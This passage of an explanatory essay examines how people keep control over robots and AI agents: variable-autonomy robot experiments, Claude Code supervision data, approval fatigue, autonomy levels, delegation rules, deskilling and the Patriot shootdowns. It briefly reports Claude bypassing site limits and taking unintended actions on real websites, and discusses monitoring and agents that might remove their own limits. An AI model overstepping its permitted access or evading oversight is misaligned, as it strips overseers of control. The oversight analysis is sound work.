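Experiments with a single search robot looked at a simpler kind of handover, in which only the driving changes hands. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework for controlling a remotely operating mobile robot*, had people take a simulated robot through a maze and back. At one place on the route, noise disturbed the robot's laser sensor, which made it worse at driving itself. At another, the participant had to solve puzzles about rotated shapes, which distracted them from driving. They did the task by joystick, by clicking destinations for the robot to reach by itself, and with the freedom to switch between the two. These are the averages for the 23 people with usable data:

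| | Time | Collisions | Perceived workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joystick only** | 430 s | 2.4 | 48 |
| **Robot drives itself** | 484 s | 0.6 | 35 |
| **Person can switch** | 414 s | 0.6 | 41 |

When people could switch between driving with the joystick and letting the robot drive itself, they were slightly faster than with the joystick alone and had as few collisions as when the robot always drove itself. They had all passed a training course first, and they evidently learned when to hand over the driving and when to take it back. The maze was well suited to switching, though, because the robot and the person never had trouble at the same time. In a burning warehouse, smoke may blind the robot just as the commander has to deal with a trapped firefighter, leaving neither able to drive well.

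Chiou and colleagues later added software that could switch modes as well. Sixteen of the original participants came back after seven months and drove through the same maze. They averaged 374 seconds, down from 419 when only they could switch modes, and they found the task easier. "Even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful," one said. But practice may explain much of the improvement, since the software made an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and none for four of the participants.

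The advantage disappeared in a real building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, used a real robot to search three areas of a university building for toys representing living and dead victims. One office contained an unmapped box, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had poor WiFi. People took 328 seconds when only they could switch, 350 seconds when the software could switch too, and 366 seconds with the joystick alone. Only the difference between 328 and 366 seconds was statistically significant.

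In the real building, participants and software sometimes competed for control of the robot. For example, when some people drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the software took over because it only measured progress towards the planned destination. They then took control back. Control switched 15 times per run when both could switch it, compared with 9 when only the person could. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have wasted time, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

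The participant's only goal in the maze was to reach the other end, and the software had this information. In the offices, people found reasons to depart from the plan that the software could not detect. This difference is consistent with the idea that a more complex setting makes it harder for a machine to judge when a person needs help. But the building, the task and some of the participants also changed between the experiments, so complexity may not be the whole explanation.

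### Where control and results parted

The designs that gave good results usually let the machine do routine work while a person handled some of the decisions or could take over. Dividing patients between the person and the machine, and letting the robot's driver switch modes, both beat the machine working alone and, allowing for the practice effect in the triage study, the person working alone. This supports the view that a team can do well without a person doing everything. The evidence about control is weaker, because the driving experiments didn't measure it and the triage experiment relied mostly on compliance with guidelines.

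In the firefighting experiment, the agents achieved the same results with different amounts of human control. One agent made most of the morally sensitive decisions, and participants left nearly three-quarters of the doubtful ones to it. A brigade that only counted rescued victims would have missed this. Nothing went visibly wrong because the agent followed sensible rules, but with worse rules, people could have died under the same passive supervision.

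People who receive advice from a teammate can feel more in control than they are. The advice design gave good results in the triage experiment and felt best to the professionals, but people also passed on an adviser's bias without correcting it. Tests of this design should therefore include bad advice and measure how often people reject it, since asking people whether they feel in control would not reveal the problem.

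The evidence against full autonomy under prior instructions is more consistent. This design led to worse compliance and survival in one triage study, and professionals felt uninvolved in the other. But the evidence concerns a particular agent that added up a few numbers, and nobody could intervene. A commander who could recall the robots would have more control than these participants had, even if the robots did just as much of the work.

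### How far the results carry over

None of the team-design experiments above varied how calm or busy the same task was, so they don't directly test the claim that people need to do more of the work themselves as a setting becomes more complex and changes faster. A suitable experiment would compare a hands-on design with a delegated one under both conditions. For example, if the hands-on team scored 80 in a calm fire and 70 in a fast one, while the delegated team scored 75 and 50, the hands-on team's lead would grow from 5 points to 20, which would support the claim. If the hands-on team instead fell to 45 in the fast fire and the delegated team only to 65, the delegated team would lead by 20 points, which would count against it. An experiment at a single speed can't show how the gap between the designs changes with speed. The experiment would also have to measure control in each condition,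 because the score might rise while control falls.

The firefighting study and the two triage studies that compared designs are not fully independent. TNO researchers took part in all three, helped devise the designs they tested, and used the same simulation software. This overlap makes replication by other groups more valuable, but it is no reason to distrust the results, several of which went against the researchers' expectations.

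Most participants in the comparisons were students or other volunteers, and no lives were at stake. A fire officer might supervise more carefully, or might supervise less well under pressure. The seven health professionals who were interviewed also lost track of the overall situation and deferred to advice, which suggests that experience doesn't remove the main problems, but seven people are too few to show how common this is.

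The agents in the triage and firefighting experiments followed fixed rules. This made the experiments easier to repeat, but it limits how well the results apply to more capable agents. The ranking of the designs by guideline compliance is the finding most likely to change with more capable agents. If the triage agent had judged patients better than the participants did, the round in which it made every decision might have ranked highest.

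Findings about people's behaviour are more likely to last. People in these studies accepted plausible advice, overlooked a large change in how many decisions reached them, and left decisions to machines when they could have taken them back. A more capable machine could make all three behaviours more common, because supervisors would have fewer reasons to doubt it. It would also be less predictable than an agent that adds up points, so a supervisor who learned its behaviour in one session might have to relearn it after the next update.

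## Working with language-model agents

Agents built on language models are the hardest teammates to learn in one session because they have no fixed list of responses. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to reply in text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a file editor, a web browser or an email account. The model reads a request and writes an instruction for one of the tools. Other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. This continues until the model finishes, stops for user input, or somebody interrupts it.

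Suppose the fire brigade's administrator gives such an agent access to the building inspection records and tells it to tidy them up and write to owners whose inspections are overdue. As with the robots, the administrator has control if the work stays within the limits they set and they know enough to change those limits in time.

### How it differs from a search robot

Ordinary language makes it easy to instruct an agent, but the instructions can be ambiguous. "Tidy up the inspection records" could mean correcting the spelling, merging entries or deleting old ones. Two entries for the same warehouse on the same day may be duplicates, or they may record a failed inspection and a second visit that afternoon. A colleague in the office would probably know which, but the agent might guess.

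The agent's actions are also open-ended. Unlike a search robot with a few ways past a fallen shelf, the agent can write a new program for the job. This helps with cases that nobody foresaw, but the administrator cannot study the possible actions beforehand. It is more practical to limit what the agent can access, such as which files it can change and whether it can send email.

It also produces more than people can comfortably read. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each user message led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that output at 240 words a minute takes ten minutes. If an agent works alone for ten minutes and someone then needs ten minutes to read its output, the fan-out is 2, as it was for the robots in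 smoke. Yet people now run several agents at once, and agents can start further agents.

The office has a large advantage over the fire because the inspection records, though complex, mostly stay the same while the administrator thinks. The agent sets the pace of the work, so pausing it does little more than delay the work. That changes once the agent acts on the outside world. If it sends a letter telling an owner to close a building, pausing the agent won't stop the letter's effects.

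### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. A *turn* lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

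People supervised differently as they gained experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| **Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals** | About 20% | Over 40% |
| **Turns that the user interrupted** | 5% | About 9% |

The first row compares users with fewer than 50 sessions to users who had reached 750. Anthropic interprets the two changes as a shift from checking each action before it happens, which leaves new users little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

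A typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent of each other, new users would interrupt at least once in 19% of such sessions and experienced users in 31%, so even experienced users would let most sessions run without interrupting.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%).

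Data from other companies' agents, which use Claude through a programming interface, seem to show the opposite. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The two patterns can both be true. If an agent asks one question in a ten-step task and three in a 100-step task, it asks more questions in the longer task, but a smaller share of its actions involve a person.

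In the roughly 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed for its report on expertise, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This division is close to the command by intent that armies practise, though nobody required users to adopt it.

People who knew the subject of their task delegated more per message. Anthropic had a model rate each user's apparent expertise at their task. Experts' messages each set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' still ended in success supported by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices gave up on 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, while everyone else did so on 5% to 7%. These results fit the requirement that a person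 in control must know enough to redirect the work. However, the model inferred expertise partly from whether people corrected the agent, so people may have been rated as experts because they steered well.

### What the usage figures leave open

An interruption rate doesn't measure whether people interrupt at the right times. Suppose two users each watch 100 turns, ten of which contain a serious mistake, and each user interrupts nine times. If one catches eight of the mistakes and the other catches one, they have the same interruption rate, but only the first has much control. Telling them apart requires knowing which turns went wrong, including those that nobody stopped.

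The rise with experience may have causes other than better judgement. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The default settings push beginners towards approving each action. People who dislike supervising an agent may also stop using it, which would make the remaining experienced users a different group from beginners.

A drop in interventions is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff probably had less to correct, but they may also have been checking less.

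Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million individual actions by outside customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, but the true share is probably lower because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, and the overall 73% does not show whether people checked those. Some of the actions were probably tests, and some customers may review the work later in ways that Anthropic cannot observe.

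Software work also made up almost half of the actions. People in other offices may find it harder to move from approving each action to stepping in occasionally, because an administrator cannot test whether a letter will alarm a grieving owner the way a programmer can test whether code works.

### Approving almost everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests and argues that many of those approvals were not meaningful reviews. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

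A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of actions if 97% were safe. Oversight is better measured by how often people stop the dangerous ones. In a test by Anthropic, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a site for software developers. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

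This is the strongest evidence so far against keeping control by having people approve every action. These people had the authority to refuse, the command was in front of them and the agent was waiting, yet they let 910 dangerous commands through. The catch rate alone does not show that the checker is better, because a checker that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. But Anthropic says automatic checking did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested.

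In August 2026 the company made automatic checking the default for most of its individual and team plans. The company reports that, among business customers that adopted automatic checking, people using it complete about 25% more proposed code changes. Those users chose the setting, so they may have been more productive anyway.

Automatic checking helps with the first half of the control test because it keeps more of the agent's actions within limits. It helps less with the second half because the company decides most of what the checker blocks, and a user who doesn't know those rules can't tell which limits are missing. The checker might stop the agent from deleting the whole inspection database but let it merge two separate inspections, because only the brigade knows that the difference between them matters.

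If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge the most doubtful part of the work, possibly after hours of not watching it. The request may at least alert them that something unusual is happening, which one more in a series of routine requests would not.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to actions. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so this does not measure how many bad plans they catch. But a plan is short, arrives before the work starts and concerns what the user wants, which most users know better than the effects of a technical command. The administrator would probably notice a plan to "delete all but the latest entry for each address" but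 could easily miss the same decision in the fortieth command.

### Levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user. The paper describes five levels by what the user still has to do. The last column applies these levels to the inspection records.

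| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Operator | Plan and direct the work, calling on the agent for help | The administrator edits the records and asks the agent to find an entry |
| **2** | Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, edit the agent's output and take over at any time | The agent merges entries while the administrator writes the letters |
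| **3** | Consultant | Give feedback and preferences, perhaps without being able to take over directly | The agent does both jobs and asks what counts as a duplicate |
| **4** | Approver | Remove obstacles and sign off important actions | The agent asks only before sending the letters |
| **5** | Observer | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch | The agent sends the letters by itself |

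Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's ability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before each step, or let a simple one run alone on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends on the agent's tools. A program that does sums in the background all day has high autonomy but little agency, because its only tool is a calculator. The brigade can therefore limit an agent by requiring more consultation or by withholding a tool such as the email account.

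The levels are more informative than the phrase "human in the loop" because they specify what the person can do. Wilson and colleagues would also ask what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. By these criteria, an observer has little control. They can read the log but can't use it to steer the agent, and their only way to intervene is to switch the agent off. That would stop the letters, but the observer could not tell the agent to leave out owners who have already booked an inspection.

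An approver may have little more control than an observer. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a single approval first, and conclude that the risks are similar. They leave open how to keep people from approving actions without properly reviewing them, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are important enough to need approval.

They also propose *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit an agent to an independent body, with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given autonomy level. The body would test the agent and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, tools and setting. If someone later connected the inspection agent to an email account, the certificate would lapse until the body tested the agent again. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and ties the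 higher ones to stricter governance.

A certificate could establish that the agent asks before sending letters, but not that anybody reads the letters. In the proposed test, evaluators first run the agent without help, then increase user involvement until it completes enough of its tasks. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, but a brigade concerned about control also has to know how much supervision keeps the agent within its limits, which the test also leaves out. For example, an agent could finish the records without help but delete the evidence of a failed inspection while doing so.

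### Rules for handing over work

Another approach sets the amount of supervision by the task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how a person or an agent delegates it. Three of them matter most for control:

- **Verifiability** is how easily someone can check the result.
- **Reversibility** is how far someone can undo the effects.
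- **Criticality** is how serious a failure would be.

Their main rule, *contract-first decomposition*, is to delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. Otherwise, the delegator splits the task until each piece can be checked. "Tidy up the records" fails this test because nobody has said what "tidy" means. The administrator could instead ask for a list of suspected duplicates, check it against the inspectors' diaries, and only then allow the agent to merge the confirmed ones.

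What happens after a failure depends on whether it can be reversed. If the agent drafts a bad letter, it can try again or pass the job to another agent. If the failure is irreversible and serious, the work must stop at once or go to a person. The administrator can also make sending letters more reversible by holding them all until the next morning. That delay does little harm with overdue inspections, but a commander could not hold a rescue overnight.

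Permissions follow the same logic. An agent can have standing access for routine, reversible work. For serious work, it gets access only for that task and only while the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. An agent that delegates part of its work to another agent may pass on only the permissions that part requires. For example, an agent that checks addresses for the inspection agent could read the address column and nothing else.

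If the administrator's agent hands work to a second agent, which hands some of it to a third, the administrator cannot realistically audit the third. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the one it delegated to and sign a report, so that the administrator receives a record of the whole chain. However, a longer chain is more likely to include an unsound check. If each of three checks has a 90% chance of being sound, and they fail independently, the chance that all three are sound is about 73%.

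A request's meaning can also change as agents pass it along. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *zone of indifference* from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. Agents that comply with anything their safety rules do not forbid have a wide zone of indifference. The second agent might change the administrator's "overdue" to "no inspection this year", and the third might change that to "non-compliant" and send letters threatening owners with closure. Each step is harmless enough to pass a safety filter.

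To stop this, they want agents to recognise ambiguous requests, even those no safety rule forbids, and challenge them or ask a person to check them. For instance, the second agent would ask what "overdue" means before passing the job on.

In a long chain it can also be unclear who is accountable for the result. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that at certain points an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from a person. Software has no money to pay damages, so in practice a company would have to accept the liability. Tomašev and colleagues also want the system to make people think harder about uncertain cases and to let routine ones through, because constant requests make people approve by habit. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands supports this.

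These rules are a proposal. *AESP* (2026), which tries to turn them into a payment system for agents, describes them as conceptual and their implementation as still open. The rules are also easiest to follow on the tasks that need them least. Splitting a task works well when the pieces have right answers, but an agent has no test it could run to check whether a letter is tactful, and checking every letter by hand would bring back the reading problem. The brigade could write one standard letter itself and let the agent fill in only the address and date.

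### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that some agents should not be built even with good delegation rules. They argue that risks to people rise as users give up more control. In simpler agents, developers decide which functions the software contains, even if the model chooses when to use them. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints could create processes its designers never foresaw, and might override the limits on it. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify this, and prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

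They reached this view by sorting the claimed benefits and harms of agents under values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They judge that risks to safety, privacy and security grow with autonomy. They expect autonomy to improve efficiency if the system is accurate and reduce it if it isn't. They reasoned about what could go wrong, and did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

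In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example supports human control when people have a second source of information. Someone who sees only an agent's own summary of its work has nothing to compare it with.

Feng and colleagues allow two exceptions. A fully autonomous agent may be acceptable in a closed test environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world, and an agent may do better alone when the material is too complex for the user to understand. The first exception is reasonable as long as the environment really is closed. The second is a reason only for the user not to edit the work, since they could still set limits and stop the agent.

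Whether fully autonomous agents exist yet depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that none are in operation, but Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts any agent that creates and executes new code at the top level, and coding agents do this every day. Many of them still ask questions, accept corrections and work with restricted permissions, so Feng and colleagues would place them several levels lower. Writing new code therefore cannot be what makes an agent unacceptable. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" points to a better objection, which is that an agent should not be able to remove its own limits or prevent people from stopping it. This argument is strong, and it doesn't require people to approve each action, which they do badly.

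It does require the limits to hold. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

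### Can people see, predict and redirect these agents?

Johnson and colleagues asked designers to build in observability, predictability and directability. Language-model agents have these properties to different degrees. They leave detailed records, so in principle almost everything they do is observable, but the volume of records makes them difficult to review. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching about 481 million records of its models' work for signs of unauthorised access to outside systems. A first automatic scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each of those would need about 77 working years.

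In August 2026, staff found an incident from January in records that an earlier automated search had missed. Such records let investigators work out what happened, but a supervisor who learns of an action seven months later cannot control it. Supervisors who use one model to check another then need to know whether the checker is reliable. They also cannot rely on the agent's own account alone, because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, the reasoning a model writes down does not always match what happens inside it.

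Predictability is the weakest of the three. A user can expect Claude Code to ask more questions on harder tasks, but can't count on it to ask the right ones. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The brigade can predict that an agent without an email account won't send email far more reliably than it can predict what an agent with an account will do.

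Directability is strongest while the agent is still working. The administrator can pause it, explain in a sentence that same-day entries may be separate visits, and let it continue, which is easier than reprogramming a robot. But the instruction has to reach every agent in the chain, and the administrator cannot recall a letter that has already been sent.

The brigade can test all this on a copy of its records before the agent touches the real ones. It could plant same-day entries that look like duplicates but aren't, and put a harmful plan among several good ones to see whether the administrator rejects it. It could also let a second agent take over part of the job, then give a stop order and measure the time until both agents have stopped. An administrator who passes in the first hour should take the test again after approving 50 harmless requests.

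## What happens to control as the machines' share grows

An administrator may pass that test for the inspection records, another for an agent that plans the staff rota, and a third for one that orders equipment. After each handover, somebody still has to read the exceptions and correct the instructions. Separate tests don't show whether the administrator can do all of this work at once.

### Twenty tasks fill the hour

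Suppose each delegated task needs three minutes of a person's attention an hour. One task takes up 5% of the hour, so the person can easily supervise it. Each later task adds the same small amount, but twenty tasks fill the hour. The person then has no time for a 21st, although it is no harder to supervise than the first. If performance drops once people are busy more than 70% of the time, as in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, it starts to drop when the 15th task is added.

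The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person needs to give each delegated task some attention to stay in control of it.
2. The person's attention is limited.
3. Organisations judge each delegation separately, by asking whether the person could supervise that task.
4. A series of delegations can therefore each pass the test and together leave the person without control.

The first premise is weaker for very reliable machines in stable settings. A thermostat, for example, doesn't need three minutes of supervision an hour. If better agents reduced the time per task to one minute an hour, the person could supervise 60 tasks, although the organisation might then delegate 70. The third premise describes a habit that organisations can change.

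Adding up the minutes also leaves out problems between tasks. Twenty tasks form 190 pairs that might affect each other, and the 21st adds 20 more. The rota agent might give leave to the only two people who can drive the ladder truck, while the equipment agent hires a replacement that only those two can drive. Both agents stay within their limits, but the brigade has no ladder truck it can use that week.

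### Ways to stretch attention, and what they cost

Adding people helps only up to a point, because they have to spend time keeping each other informed. Suppose one person can supervise 20 tasks, and each member of a team spends five minutes an hour keeping up with each colleague. Two people can then supervise about 37 tasks, and six can supervise 70. A seventh person adds nothing, and an eighth lowers the total to about 67. Dividing the tasks into separate groups would reduce the time spent keeping up, but then people might not notice if the rota and the equipment orders conflict.

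A team can also pool its attention, so that whoever is free takes the next problem. This works well when some tasks need little attention while others need a lot. But the person who takes a problem may know nothing about its history and has to catch up first. Pooling also fails when many tasks need help at the same time, as Waymo's cars did during the power cut.

The third option is to check groups of tasks. If one person spends five minutes reading a summary of five tasks instead of 15 minutes checking them individually, they can cover 60 tasks. But a summary might show that 98% of inspection letters went out on time and leave out that the other 2% were all for care homes.

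Senior people have always worked from summaries. A chief fire officer can control a brigade without watching every hose, but relies on officers who understand the work and may report a problem that the forms don't cover. If machines replace those officers too, the chief needs another way to find out what the summaries omit.

### Losing practice

Freeing up an hour of people's time restores their attention but not a skill they have lost. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including taking over when the machine can't handle a situation. People then face the hardest cases without the routine work that used to keep them in practice. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant often used to run it by hand, so they have skills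 that their successors may never acquire.

Suppose a firefighter steers a robot through 200 buildings a year, ten of them difficult. If the robot learns to handle the 190 ordinary buildings, the firefighter steers it only ten times a year, always in difficult buildings. If it then learns to handle nine of those, the firefighter steers it once a year, in the one building it still can't handle.

### Two colonoscopy studies

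Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss among doctors in Poland in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The study measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in the three months before AI entered routine use and the three months after.

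The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before continuous exposure to AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. At those rates, they would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per thousand, with a margin of error from about 16 to 105. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that this exposure "might" reduce detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

The review treats the finding as an early signal because the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. The Decoder adds that the study involved only one AI system.

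A later Norwegian trial didn't find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
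| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because they measured performance at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss in performance may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. They also mention an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the screen when AI was helping. The Polish doctors may have kept their skill but searched less thoroughly out of habit.

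The Norwegian result has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group also had well over a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. Extra practice could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study a reassuring signal.

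The Polish and Norwegian studies only partly test Bainbridge's concern, because the doctors still did every examination themselves. A firefighter whose robots do all the searching gets far less practice than a doctor whose screen marks polyps. The studies do suggest that an organisation should measure how well its people work without the machine, including during periods when they normally use it.

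### Air defence since the 1970s

Air-defence crews have been handing work to machines for about 50 years. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air-defence systems, from guns that protect ships to missiles that intercept other missiles. Navies began developing modern versions of these guns in the 1970s because older defences reacted too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Later upgrades let air-defence systems track more targets and react faster. In automatic mode, several of the systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target.

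Over the same period, operators went from actively controlling these systems to mostly supervising them. Bode and Watts attribute this to many small software updates rather than one decision to hand over control. They call the remaining job minimal but "impossibly complex". The operator has little to do from moment to moment, yet must understand the system well enough to notice a mistake and stop it within seconds.

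Their catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing. They also chose accidents for detailed study, and accidents can show how human control fails but not how often operators prevent a mistake.

The American Patriot missile system is an example of how the steps can add up. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) tells its history, drawing on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the system. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where objects are much easier to mistake for one another. The US Army therefore told crews not to use automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in 1984.

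From 1988, upgrades let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army considered this a great success, although a congressional report later found that Patriot had shot down fewer than 9% of the Scuds. According to Hawley, the Army then trusted automatic mode too much, used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

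### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft didn't answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power fault that its crew didn't know about.

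The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew less about the aircraft around them. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

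Commanders then wanted a second look before the system fired, so they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that, with the new check in place, readying the launchers would make them fire automatically. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F-18 instead and killed its pilot.

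Patriot's record looks quite different depending on what we count. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of its 11 engagements. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, even a tiny error rate can kill friendly crews.

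The history supports the argument from accumulated delegations but also complicates it. The Army's use of automatic mode, the shorter training and the missing equipment each made the others more dangerous. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to act, and their problem was too little information and too little reason to doubt the system, rather than too many tasks. People can therefore gradually lose control as they lose knowledge, even when the number of tasks stays the same.

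The history does not show that crews should do everything by hand. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives ship self-defence as a case where keeping a person in the loop can make the system perform worse. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions, which would still allow the machine to handle the rest.

### Could a whole society lose control this way?

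In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to economies, governments and cultures. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over them through many ordinary decisions to use AI, even if no AI system seizes power.

According to one argument, institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, people lose their main source of income and their power to withhold labour. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

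Competition discourages companies from holding back, because one that checks its AI closely may lose to one that doesn't. Losing control in one area also makes losing it in others more likely. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich but lose their say over the economy or, in a worse case, become unable to afford basic necessities.

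Good control of each machine doesn't guarantee a good overall result, as with the two self-driving cars that both took the motorway. Suppose 100 insurers each let an agent decide which buildings to cover, and each has a person who can overrule it. If every agent learns that old warehouses are unprofitable, no old warehouse can get insurance, even though nobody decided this and each insurer may be content with its own agent.

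Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this scenario technology drives events with little resistance from society, and that the scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology, and any of this could change or reverse the trend. Jedlička expects that the conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive, and doesn't conclude that the future is safe.

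Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that people may notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because the companies that benefit will have growing power over politics and culture. This explains why resistance could fail, but not why it would fail everywhere and permanently.

Another objection is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners vote, own property and often benefit substantially from government spending. But they live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom expect to become pensioners, so we may not be able to infer from their position what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

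The claim about competition is the most convincing part of the argument. Air defence is a small example, since faster missiles made it hard for any armed force to refuse faster automation. The claim that the loss would be permanent is much more speculative. Institutions can take decisions back, as the US Air Force did after the second Patriot shootdown, when it removed the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. But it acted only after two aircraft had been destroyed, and a slow loss of influence may never produce such an obvious warning.

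### Measures against drift

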